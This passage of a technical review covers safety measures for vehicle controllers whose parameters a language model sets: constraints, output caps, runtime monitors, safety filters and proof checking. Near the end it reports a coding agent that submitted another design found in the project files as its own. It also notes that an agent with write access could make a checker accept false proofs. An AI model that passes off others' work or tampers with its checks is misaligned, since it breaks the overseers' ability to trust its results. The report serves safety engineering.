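With a penalty of 8 against a comfort weight of 1, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 33, and it would hit the obstacle at 11.5 m/s (about 42 km/h). The penalty is too low, though it doesn't look low. The solver would return no error, because this plan minimizes its objective.

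The limit holds when the penalty ρ is at least 12, but 12 is not a safe value in general. The penalty must be at least 2w times the required braking, where w is the comfort weight. If a language model doubles w for a dizzy passenger and leaves ρ at 12, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 67 metres to stop. An emergency that requires 8 m/s² raises the threshold to 16 even with the original comfort weight.

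A penalty on the square of the shortfall never fully enforces the limit. With the penalty weight ρ at 12, the car would brake at 5.5 m/s² and stop after 36 metres. A higher ρ would bring the braking closer to 6 m/s² without reaching it. Zarrouki and colleagues combine a linear penalty with a squared one.

A hard constraint, a ≥ 6, removes the dependence on ρ. The MPC is then restricted to plans that brake at 6 or more, and it selects 6 whatever the comfort weight is. Changing the weights can still change how the car drives, but only among plans that satisfy the constraint.

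### When no valid plan exists

Hard constraints can make the problem infeasible, which means that no solution satisfies all of them. If a constraint requires braking at 6 m/s² but the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 5, the solver returns no plan at the moment when the car most needs to brake.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) describes a highway planner that keeps hard limits on steering and acceleration but lets the collision constraints be violated at a penalty, so the solver always has a plan to return. This division makes sense because a car can always obey limits on its own commands, but another driver can cut in and make the required gap impossible. The planner also has a softer safety region around each vehicle, which the car enters only if necessary.

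If the collision constraint is soft, the designer has to fix its penalty high enough for every weight the language model may choose. In the braking example, if the comfort weight is at most 3 and the car never needs to brake harder than 9 m/s², the penalty must be at least 2 × 3 × 9 = 54. The car then brakes less than it needs to only when it physically cannot brake harder.

A plan can also be valid now but lead to a position where no valid plan is left. Suppose the MPC plans only 1 second ahead, and the car can brake at up to 6 m/s². At 20 m/s with an obstacle 40 metres away, holding the speed is a valid plan, since the car covers only 20 metres in that second. Half a second later the obstacle is 30 metres away, and the car needs 33 metres to stop. Only steering around the obstacle could now prevent a crash, yet the MPC keeps finding valid plans for at least another half second.

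The remedy is a condition on the end of every plan. The car must end each plan slowly enough to stop in the space that remains:

$$\frac{v_N^2}{2 \times 6} \le d_N$$

Here v_N is the speed at the end of the plan and d_N is the distance still left to the obstacle. If a plan meets this condition, the controller can apply its first step, then form a valid plan for the next cycle by keeping the remaining steps and adding a moment of full braking at the end. Each valid plan therefore guarantees another for the next cycle, for as long as the car drives. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

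The argument holds only if the limits stay the same from one step to the next, which is not guaranteed when a language model can edit them. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and a passenger asks for a gentler ride. The model lowers the maximum braking from 6 to 3 m/s². The car now needs 67 metres to stop, so no valid plan exists, even though the change seemed cautious and both limits are reasonable.

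Cost weights can't break the guarantee in this way, because they affect which valid plan the controller chooses, not whether one exists. But Zarrouki and colleagues warn that unsuitable weights can make the problem infeasible. Without a condition on the end of the plan, bad weights can lead the controller to steer the car into a position from which no valid plan exists. Badly scaled weights can also prevent a solver from finding a plan that does exist.

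If the limits must change during a drive, the software can first check that a valid plan exists under the new ones and otherwise keep the old ones, as Atsuta and colleagues' controller does when it switches tasks. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) develops a general version. Its method guarantees a valid plan at each switch, and stability too, provided that the system stays in each mode for a minimum time that depends on the mode. It does this partly by letting the plan's length vary. A shorter plan has fewer steps in which to reach a safe end state, and in Long and colleagues' system the language model chose the length.

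### When the vehicle differs from the model

All these guarantees hold for the vehicle model inside the MPC. If the plan is based on braking at 6 m/s² and the road allows only 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s stops after 40 metres instead of 33. An unmodelled dead time of 0.3 seconds adds another 6 metres. A designer can cover such errors with a margin, for instance by planning with a deceleration the car can achieve on any road in its operational design domain.

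Fast solvers add their own error. In each cycle, Fischer and colleagues' planner replaces the curved boundary around another vehicle with a straight one, which is accurate only near the trajectory the planner started from, so a plan can satisfy the straight boundary and still cross the curved one. The planner partly compensates by treating all vehicles as somewhat larger than they are.

A margin doesn't help if the vehicle model leaves out the hazard. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that can roll over on rough ground. A common model for model predictive control assumes that the ground is flat on the scale of the vehicle, that all wheels touch it and that the suspension doesn't move. With this model, a limit on lateral acceleration prevents the vehicle from cornering so fast that it tips. The limit doesn't protect against rollover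 when one wheel hits a bank of earth at speed, or when the vehicle crosses quickly between slopes that lean in opposite directions.

Baxter and colleagues therefore used a model that predicts roll and pitch, with a limit based on how much more energy it would take to tip the vehicle over. Across 9,900 simulated and 48 full-scale physical trials, they report fewer rollovers than with the flat-ground model. An engineer who asked a language model for a better lateral-acceleration limit would still have been limiting the wrong quantity.

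### Caps on steering and braking

A cap on the final command works with any controller because it doesn't depend on how the controller computed the command. openpilot, the driver-assistance system used in DrivingBench, runs such caps on a separate small processor called the panda, which checks the commands that pass between openpilot's main computer and the car's own network.

comma.ai's page *Safety* says openpilot's steering limits follow an international standard for lane keeping. At the limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways, which gives an attentive driver time to react. openpilot generally limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². The acceleration limit is lower for Toyotas, at 1.5 m/s². The braking limit is higher for General Motors cars, at 4 m/s², to leave a margin for downhill slopes. On Toyotas that accept a steering angle, openpilot can turn the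 steering wheel into a bend at no more than about 7.5 degrees per second at 75 mph (121 km/h), and back at no more than about 13.

Such caps work against commands that are too strong. In the steering example from the previous section, the car swung ever wider at 20 m/s because its steering responded 0.2 seconds late. Moving 1 metre in 0.9 seconds takes a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². If a cap limited the car's sideways acceleration to that value, a standard approximation suggests that the swing would stop growing at roughly 7 cm to either side and repeat about once a second. The ride would be unpleasant, but on a straight road the car would stay in its lane and the tyres would keep their grip. In a bend that already takes 2 m/s², only 0.5 m/s² would be left for corrections towards the inside.

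A cap on braking cannot correct braking that is too weak. The car in the braking example applied 4 m/s² when it needed 6, and that command passes any cap at 4 or above, while a command of zero passes every cap. A cap can also prevent a car from braking as hard as it needs to. At openpilot's cap of 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s takes 57 metres to stop. If it has to stop in 33 metres, it depends on its driver or on the manufacturer's own emergency braking.

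A cap also allows steering that is too weak. A car travelling at 20 m/s that doesn't steer into a bend with a radius of 200 metres will be about 1 metre off its line after one second.

comma.ai accepts this openly. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that in a level 2 system, where a driver supervises at all times, "doing nothing is always a safe option". Users must never rely on the car to take an action, only on it not to jerk the wheel or to keep acting after they have pressed the brake. Without a driver ready to take over, doing nothing is often the most dangerous option, and the caps lose the assumption that made them sufficient.

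A minimum level of braking would have to change with the distance to whatever is ahead, so a fixed number can't enforce it. Enforcing it requires a component that monitors the vehicle and corrects its commands while it drives.

### What the language model must not be able to change

openpilot's rules for people who modify it are a useful pattern. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* invites users to experiment with the neural networks, the tuning and the controls, but tells them to leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. Anyone who publishes a version with changed safety code must, according to *Safety*, keep the full set of safety tests, pass all of them and give up the openpilot name. Numbers from a language model belong on the side of the tuning.

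For a controller based on MPC, the division could look like this:

| Number | May the language model change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weights | Yes, from a checked catalogue or within tested ranges | They rank valid plans |
| Target speed | Yes, below a fixed ceiling | The ceiling holds whatever the model returns |
| Penalties for soft constraints | No | A low one cancels the limit |
| Limits on cornering, braking, gaps and road edge | No | Looser ones permit a crash, and tighter ones can leave no valid plan |
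| Length of the plan and its end condition | No | Recursive feasibility depends on them |
| Vehicle model, including dead time | No | Every limit on the plan relies on it |
| Catalogue, ranges and actuator caps | No | They are the checks on the model's own output |

The fourth row rules out the arrangement in MPCxLLM, where six of the eleven numbers the language model can set are constraints. The cost weights can still give a passenger gentle braking while leaving full braking available in an emergency.

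An instruction in the prompt is not enough to enforce the division, so the software that receives the model's answer should discard everything except the permitted fields. The model should also have no write access to the files or the processor that hold the limits. It then can't raise the cornering limit, even if it misreads its task or follows text on a lorry in front of the camera.

A feedback law or a steering network makes no plan that a constraint could apply to, so the only bounds left are ranges on the parameters and caps on the commands. Fable's ten unsimulated repairs of the tractor's network obeyed both, but the tractor still left the path with eight of them.

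## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A fixed cap lets a car brake at 4 m/s² whether the obstacle ahead is 20 metres away or 200. A runtime monitor takes the distance into account. It is a separate component that checks the vehicle's behaviour and switches to a simpler fallback controller when the main controller should not stay in charge. If the monitor and fallback both work, safety would depend on them, so engineers may not need to check whether a language model's gains or weights are any good.

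### The Simplex architecture

Engineers use the name Simplex for this pairing of a main controller with a fallback. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tests it on one-tenth-scale cars and compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The main controller can be of any kind, even a network that nobody understands. The fallback does much less, often just braking the car in its lane, so that engineers can check it thoroughly.

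The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the fallback controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases this decision on whether the vehicle's state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the vehicle within all its safety limits from then on. The car in the previous section had not yet broken any limit, but its state was no longer recoverable because it needed 33 metres to stop and had only 30. The monitor has to trigger the switch while the state is still recoverable, well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

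*S3A* (2012) lists early uses of fallback controllers in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Its design puts the fallback and the switching logic on a separate chip, so that malware in the main computer can't reach them. Openpilot similarly keeps its command limits on a separate processor.

### The last moment to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and the main controller is wrongly accelerating at a. The monitor needs a time t to detect the problem and hand over, and the fallback then brakes at b. The car needs a total distance of

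$$D = v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2 + \frac{(v + a\,t)^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, with t at 0.3 seconds and a at 2 m/s², the car covers 6.1 metres before the brakes act, and its speed rises to 20.6 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 35.4 metres, so the monitor must trip at least 41.5 metres from the obstacle. A monitor that used only the braking distance from 20 m/s would trip at 33 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

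The monitor checks at intervals, so the rule needs a further margin for what can happen between checks. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to trip at 44 metres.

On a surface that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance rises from 41 to 59 metres. If the monitor still trips at 41 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 11.9 m/s (43 km/h), even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

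### Correcting a command instead of switching

A safety filter changes a command as little as possible so that the vehicle stays in a safe set. One common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. In a simple version of the condition that Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of Universal Safe Stabilizing Formulas with Weighted Centroid Methodology*, state more generally, each command must satisfy

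$$\dot h \ge -\gamma\,h$$

Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. For the braking car, h can be the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a, so h changes at the rate −v − va/6. Inserting this into the condition and solving for a gives a limit on the acceleration:

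$$a \le 6\left(\frac{\gamma\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

In each cycle, the filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the value of a closest to the main controller's command that still satisfies this limit. With a single command, the answer is the lower of the command and the limit. The table shows the result at 20 m/s with γ at 1 per second, when the main controller commands 2 m/s² of acceleration.

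| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 33 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The filter therefore provides the minimum level of braking that a fixed cap can't. A γ of 3 would leave the main controller alone until about 42 metres and then correct it much more abruptly. (The example ignores delay, which would move every row further from the obstacle.)

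Such a filter can fail if h is chosen badly. If h were just the distance to the obstacle, the car could approach too fast for any permitted braking to stop it in time. A good h is hard to find for a real vehicle with sliding tyres and limited actuators.

Predictive safety filters avoid the problem by computing a complete backup plan in each cycle. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) gives a compact version for a miniature car. Apart from a term that keeps the plan smooth, the filter minimises

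$$\|u_0 - u_d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathcal{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathcal{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{X}_N$$

Here u_d is the main controller's command, u_0 the command the car will carry out, and 𝒳_N a set of states known to be safe, such as standing still beside the road. The filter is an MPC whose only objective is to interfere as little as possible. If it finds no new plan in the next cycle, it can follow the rest of the last one, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) explains. If a disturbance has pushed the vehicle into a state without any valid plan, the method in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) softens the limits and steers the vehicle back towards states that have one.

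An alternative that takes less computation is to simulate a fallback controller that already exists. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three filters that do this. In one, model predictive shielding, the software predicts what happens if the main controller drives for one more interval and the fallback then takes over. If the predicted path stays safe and ends in a safe state, the main controller keeps control. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

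Because such a filter checks each backup manoeuvre just before relying on it, engineers may not have to prove in advance that the fallback always works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a design that treats both controllers as black boxes. The approach still needs an accurate prediction and a valid manoeuvre to start from. If the fallback is poor, new manoeuvres will keep failing the check, and the vehicle will have to use the last one that passed.

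### Three driving systems with a separate check

Several groups have put such protective layers around driving software. None of the three systems below uses a language model to write controller parameters, so the results apply to the protective layer, not to parameters written by a language model.

An early example appears in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read a text description of simulated highway traffic and chose a lane. A model predictive controller (MPC) then looked for a collision-free plan in that lane. If it found none, the software reported this to GPT-4, which chose again. If no choice worked, the car kept its lane and braked.

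In five episodes with a total of 1,500 control steps, the car never collided, at an average speed of 34.3 m/s. The comparison system crashed in four of its five episodes, and a failed call to the language model spoiled the other. Five episodes are very few, since a system that crashes in one episode out of three would get through five without a crash about 13% of the time. The comparison system also used a simpler low-level controller, so its crashes don't show how much the check contributed. Wang and colleagues concede that their average delay of 1.7 seconds is unrealistic for real driving.

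Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, removed most of that delay by using a language model with only 135 million parameters, which takes 0.028 seconds per decision. They trained its last layer with reinforcement learning to choose whether to change lanes to the left, stay in lane or change lanes to the right. An MPC with barrier conditions then computes the steering and acceleration. For the vehicle ahead, h is the gap minus a distance that grows with speed, and h may fall by at most 80% in each 0.2-second step.

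The tests covered 100 simulated 60-second runs at each of three traffic densities. LA-RL completed all 100 runs in light traffic, 98 in medium traffic and 84 in dense traffic. The other 16 runs in dense traffic ended in a collision or an unsolvable planning problem, which is hard to reconcile with the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title. The barrier doesn't guarantee safety because it is a soft constraint.

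Shu and colleagues had reason to soften the barrier, since two earlier planners with hard constraints completed at most 32% of the runs in light traffic and at most 2% in dense traffic. They attribute this largely to solvers finding no valid plan or cars failing to slow down in time. But once the barrier is soft, its penalty weight affects safety again. With a lower penalty, success fell from 97.5% to 90% in one setting, from 92.5% to 87.5% in a second and from 80% to 77.5% in a third. The percentages are consistent with 40 runs per setting, so the drops would amount to three, two and one runs. That is thin evidence, though the direction is plausible. Since the penalty may still affect safety, a language model should not be free to set it either.

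The most complete fallback of the three has no language model. In *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, Emam and Gerdts (2025) run an MPC alongside an independent program, ideally on its own computer, that continuously plans a stop. A function called isSafe checks whether a plan stays within the limits. The MPC must plan with extra margins that isSafe doesn't require, so a slightly imperfect plan can still pass.

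If the MPC fails to deliver in time, the car can use a simplified plan from the same cycle, the remainder of the previous plan, or the stop. Emam and Gerdts tested these options separately, with two obstacles that forced sharp turns:

| Version | Passed both obstacles? | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | No | 14 ms |
| MPC with a basic correction of its commands | No | 20 ms |
| MPC with the remainder of the previous plan | No | 41 ms |
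| MPC with obstacles added gradually | Yes | 24 ms |
| MPC with the stopping plan | Yes | 45 ms |

The stopping plan took over repeatedly. Each time, it slowed the car, which made the problem easier to solve, so the MPC could resume. In a second scenario, overtaking a slow vehicle, all five versions succeeded. Two simulated scenarios can show how the mechanism works but not how reliable it is. The simulation also limited the number of solver steps instead of enforcing a real deadline.

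### Wrong assumptions about the road

The example with 41 and 59 metres depends on friction, which is hard to know in advance. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) compares its method with controllers that assume a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 for dry roads, 0.6 for wet ones or 0.3 for ice. If the fallback can use all of that grip for braking, the monitor in the example has to trip at 28 metres on a dry road, 42 on a wet one and 78 on ice. Assuming a dry road therefore risks a crash on ice, while assuming ice makes the monitor trip 50 metres too early on a dry road.

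Measuring friction while driving is of limited help because the estimate can change too late. In a highway simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the car's friction estimate changes only after the car has entered the slippery section. Suppose a car is 45 metres from an obstacle when it enters a section where it can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The monitor would not have tripped a moment earlier, but the car now needs 59 metres to stop.

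A filter with a wrong friction value can still be better than no filter. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a planner with and without a filter on 16 obstacle layouts at 4 m/s, using software that always assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the true value was 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on seven and the filtered system on one. With so few layouts, the difference at 0.70 could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the filtered system's one failure shows that the filter's guarantee did not hold at that friction level.

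The most convincing tests so far used a full-size car near the limit of its grip. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate whether the car can still stay on the track, with the friction coefficient as one of its inputs. Such a filter has to find a replacement for an unsafe command at least several times a second. This one compares 129 candidates and applies the safe one closest to the original command, or a learned recovery manoeuvre if none is safe. The car stayed on the track in every session, both when a professional driver deliberately approached the edge and when an autonomous racing controller was driving.

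Sahin and colleagues state that their network is not a certified guarantee, and they warn that a filter that assumes too much friction will treat some unrecoverable states as recoverable. They also measured the distance to the edge from the car's centre of gravity, so the outer wheels could cross the edge without this counting as a failure.

### Shared sensors

A monitor also depends on sensor data. If the main controller and the monitor use the same camera and it misses a stopped lorry, the main controller keeps accelerating, the monitor treats the road as empty, and the fallback never starts. Suppose the camera misses one such lorry in 1,000. Giving the monitor a second, fully independent sensor with the same miss rate would reduce the chance that both miss the lorry from one in 1,000 to one in a million. With real sensors, the chance falls somewhere in between, because fog or glare can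 affect both.

Simulations tend to hide this problem. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a Simplex monitor to a language-model driver, but its fallback controller is part of the simulator and receives the exact position of every road user. Emam and Gerdts assume that the positions and speeds of all obstacles are available. Wang and colleagues add uncertainty but assume that the true position always lies within the predicted range. None of these results covers obstacles that the sensors missed.

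### Needless trips and dangerous stops

A monitor can also trip when nothing is wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that this can happen because the filter in many designs tests whether the fallback would be safe, not whether the main controller would be. For example, a car 40 metres behind a stopped lorry may be about to change into an empty lane, and its main controller would pass the lorry safely. The fallback can only brake in its lane and needs 41 metres to stop, so model predictive shielding gives it control and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

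A filter called gatekeeper reduces this problem by searching for a later moment to switch. In the example, it would let the main controller continue because the fallback could safely take over after the lane change. But the car then relies on the main controller to change lanes as predicted. If a language model has just written new steering gains and the prediction leaves out the dead time, the filter may approve a lane change that the car can't complete.

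Even a justified intervention can disturb the vehicle. In a drone simulation, Ong and colleagues found that a standard filter's abrupt corrections repeatedly caused tracking errors, which a smoother formula avoided. A car that alternates between its main controller and its fallback could also become unstable, as can happen when a controller switches between two stable sets of gains, so the fallback should keep control for a minimum time.

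Emergency braking has its own risks. The fallback of Wang and colleagues brakes at

$$\frac{v_e^2 - v_l^2}{2\,g}$$

where v_e is the car's own speed, v_l the speed of the vehicle ahead and g the gap minus a margin. At 30 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, with 25 metres to spare, this gives 10 m/s², which is about as hard as a car can brake. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, 2 m/s² would be enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores the car behind, on the grounds that their car usually drives faster than the others.

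A monitor that trips needlessly can cause a crash with the car behind. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the fallback in the front car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car hits the front one at a relative speed of 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

Tests that end when the car stops can miss the danger of stopping. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) compared several monitors for a language model that drives in simulation. The one with the lowest failure rate ended the run whenever it predicted trouble, which the paper describes as cheating. Stopping is usually safe for a tractor in a field, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway at night. A fallback that can reach the hard shoulder needs steering, a map and a view of the traffic behind, so it is much harder to check than one that only brakes.

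### A human as the fallback

Many test vehicles rely on a person as the fallback, like the safety driver in DrivingBench. The distance formula shows when this is reasonable. If a driver needs 2 seconds instead of 0.3 to notice the problem and brake, the required distance at 20 m/s grows from 41 to 92 metres. If the driver needs 5 seconds, perhaps because they were looking at a phone, it grows to 200 metres. The tractor in Freising moved about 2 metres in 2 seconds, so the operator in its cab was a credible fallback, but the same person would be a much weaker fallback in a car on a motorway.

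A driver also has to recognise that something is wrong. Parameters from a language model can cause a sudden swerve, which is obvious, or make the car brake a little too gently, which looks normal until it is too late to stop.

### Do the main controller's parameters still matter?

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, says that letting a language model adjust parameters offers the best balance between guarantees and capability, because a certified controller keeps its guarantees while the model tunes it. Those guarantees hold only if the certificate covers every value the model may write. The survey's examples include the systems of Sha and colleagues and of Long and colleagues, in which important limits were soft.

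Simplex offers a better argument because its guarantee doesn't depend on the main controller. The 41-metre calculation assumes only that the main controller accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², which a cap can enforce. The best evidence comes from simulations in which Sahin and colleagues deliberately detuned a path-following controller until the vehicle drove off the track. Their filter kept the vehicle on 11 unfamiliar tracks at every friction level they tried. The filter would presumably have given the same protection against equally bad gains from a language model.

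But bad parameters can make a state unrecoverable before the monitor trips. At 20 m/s, the car with the unstable steering gains described earlier swings from side to side, and its tyres reach their grip limit when the swing reaches 20 cm to either side. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 cm of room on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane. If the monitor trips when 50 cm are left, the car is 35 cm off centre and already sliding, so a fallback controller that brakes has hardly any grip left. The monitor would have to include sideways motion and tyre forces in its definition of a recoverable state.

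Separate monitors for steering and braking are not enough to keep the vehicle safe, because steering and braking share the same tyre grip. If the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total, a bend that takes 6 m/s² leaves only 5.3 m/s² for braking, and a fallback designed to brake at 6 m/s² will stop the vehicle too late. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes more generally that giving each component its own Simplex architecture does not make the whole system safe.

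The parameters also determine how often the vehicle needs its fallback. Suppose the fallback fails once in every 10,000 activations. If a good parameter set triggers the monitor once in 1,000 hours of driving, the fallback fails once in 10 million hours. If a bad set triggers the monitor every hour, the same fallback fails once in 10,000 hours, which is 1,000 times as often.

Even that calculation is too simple, because the fallback's failure rate can change with the parameters. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained the controller of a simple simulated vehicle in stages and checked how well a monitor protected the vehicle at each stage. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the controller safer by itself but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

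An improved controller can have more accidents than the original if the monitor misses more of its errors. Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres and the monitor catches 99, so there is one accident. An improved controller makes only ten errors, but they are unusual and the monitor catches eight, so there are two accidents. A monitor's record with one set of parameters therefore doesn't establish how well it will work with the next. A language model that revises the parameters every few seconds creates a new combination of controller and monitor each time.

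So a good fallback makes the parameters irrelevant only if the vehicle matches the model, has reliable sensors and always starts from a recoverable state. Otherwise, the parameters affect both how often the fallback has to act and how likely it is to succeed. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) suggests retraining the main controller on the fallback's interventions. If a language model wrote the parameters, each intervention could likewise count as evidence against the current set, and after a few of them the software could return to an older set instead of relying on the fallback again.

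## Formal verification of a parameter set

Formal verification can reject a bad parameter set before the software loads it, whereas a monitor can act only after the vehicle has started driving on it. A steering loop's stability depends on the gains, the speed, the wheelbase and the delay, so a proof that a set of gains keeps the loop stable holds even if a language model guessed them.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) is modelled on proof-carrying code, a technique from computer security in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that the program obeys a safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before accepting the program. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so an untrusted author can search for the proof and a small trusted program can check it.

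A proof about a parameter set holds no matter who wrote the numbers, which is the best argument for letting a language model write them. But the proof covers only the property it establishes. A car whose controller is proved to prevent it from hitting the car ahead may still brake so hard that the car behind hits it.

### Lyapunov functions for gains

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero when the vehicle is exactly on its path and is otherwise positive and decreasing. If an engineer can find one for a linear loop, it proves that the error approaches zero from every starting point, so no drives need to be simulated.

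For the car in the earlier steering example, one candidate function of the lateral error e_y and the heading error e_ψ is

$$V = 0.15\,e_y^2 + 0.4\,e_y e_\psi + e_\psi^2$$

Let a and b be the lateral and heading gains, each divided by the wheelbase of 2.7 metres. Without delay, V changes with each metre driven by

$$V' = -0.4\,a\,e_y^2 + 2\,(0.15 - 0.2\,b - a)\,e_y e_\psi - 2\,(b - 0.2)\,e_\psi^2$$

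This is negative for every possible error if a is positive, b is above 0.2 and

$$0.8\,a\,(b - 0.2) > (0.15 - 0.2\,b - a)^2$$

For the gains 0.1 and 1.04, the left side is 0.0055 and the right side 0.0013, so the loop is stable at any speed.

The same function can cover a range of gains. The gains enter V′ only to the first power, so V′ for a pair halfway between two others is the average of their V′ values. So if V falls at all four corners of a rectangle of gains, it falls everywhere inside.

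| Lateral gain | Heading gain | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.0055 | 0.0013 |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.0219 | 0.0057 |
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 0.0169 | 0.0017 |
| 0.4 | 2.08 | 0.0676 | 0.0232 |

All four corners pass. A language model could write any pair in this rectangle, and the check during the drive would be four comparisons. The controller could also switch between pairs at any moment, because V keeps falling whichever pair is in use. No shared function like V can exist for the gentle and firm sets that made the car swing wider when the controller switched between them.

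But this model has no delay. With 0.2 seconds of dead time, the pair in the bottom row becomes unstable above 8.4 m/s, even though the proof covers that pair. To include the delay, an engineer has to extend the vehicle's state with the commands that have not yet taken effect, which adds four numbers at 20 cycles a second. The result then depends on speed, so the proof also has to cover a range of speeds.

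Engineers often also give a stability margin, which is how far the loop is from becoming unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the overall gain could rise before the loop reaches that point. It is about 3.1 in the speed loop with half a second of dead time and a gain of 1 per second. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop tolerates, written as an angle. In the steering example it is 76 degrees at every speed, but the same angle allows less time as speed rises. It equals the time taken to drive the 3.36 metres calculated earlier, which is 0.67 seconds at 5 m/s and only 0.11 seconds at 30 m/s. A specification for gains written by a language model should therefore state the margin in seconds at the highest permitted speed.

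### Separating the search from the check

Jain and colleagues tested separating the author from the checker on spacecraft. In one task, a craft just over a metre from its target has to dock while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. Each candidate consists of a matrix of gains K and a second matrix L, which defines the Lyapunov function V(z) = zᵀPz with P = LLᵀ. The author therefore has to supply both the controller and the Lyapunov function, which is the main part of the proof.

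The software then checks that V shrinks by at least a factor ρ in every one-second step. This is true if the matrix

$$\rho P - A_{cl}^{\top} P A_{cl}$$

is positive definite, where A_cl is the matrix that turns the present state into the next one. The software factorises this matrix in exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors, and rejects the candidate if any of the resulting pivots is not positive. A further check confirms that a craft starting from any of the mission's initial positions stays within the speed limit. All this takes milliseconds. For the best designs, Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, checks the argument again.

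A language model wrote about one in eight candidates, and random mutation produced the rest. The aim was to minimise the number of steps within which docking is guaranteed.

| Source of the candidates | Median guarantee over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and mutation | 38 steps |
| GPT-6 Astra and mutation | 38.5 steps |
| Classical optimiser that also tunes the certificate | 40 steps |
| Standard classical synthesis | 52 steps |
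| Claude Opus 5.5 and mutation | 68.5 steps |
| gpt-oss-120b and mutation | 95 steps |

The gpt-oss runs produced designs that dock slowly, but each has the same kind of guarantee as Astra's. This fits the argument about authorship, since a weak model can make a design perform worse without making its guarantee less certain. The table also gives little reason to prefer a language model here, because Jain and colleagues detected no difference between the two leading models and the classical optimiser on this task.

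The timing of the check mattered a great deal. A separate experiment, without a language model, used random mutation to search for controllers with a low simulated cost. Of 10,120 new designs, 515 passed the check when the search reserved half the places in each generation's elite for certified designs, but none passed when it selected on simulated cost alone. The researchers then looked for new certificates for the 9,399 unverified controllers that had passed a numerical stability screen, and found two.

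If a language model tunes gains from simulation results, a checker at the end could also reject nearly everything it produces. The model should get the checker's results while it is still revising the gains. The experiment covers one task with one kind of mutation, so the exact proportions will not carry over to cars.

A rejected design may still be safe. One standard controller never broke a speed limit in simulation, but the researchers found no certificate for it. They had fixed the form of the certificate in advance, and another form might have worked.

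The checking software can also be wrong, and reviews of it found two defects. A logarithm in ordinary computer arithmetic gave a bound of 10,000 steps where the exact answer was 10,001, and a script that audited the proofs relied on a build log that a program could forge, so it accepted a proof of a false statement. In a pilot run, a coding agent also found an earlier winning design among the project's files and submitted it as its own. This invalidated the comparison between optimisers but not the design's certificate. An agent with write access to the checker could do much more serious harm, such as making it accept a false proof.

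### Reachability for neural controllers

A steering network has no short list of gains to put into a Lyapunov test, except close to a straight path. That exception covers little, since six of the ten unsimulated repairs in the tractor study were stable under linear analysis but still failed.

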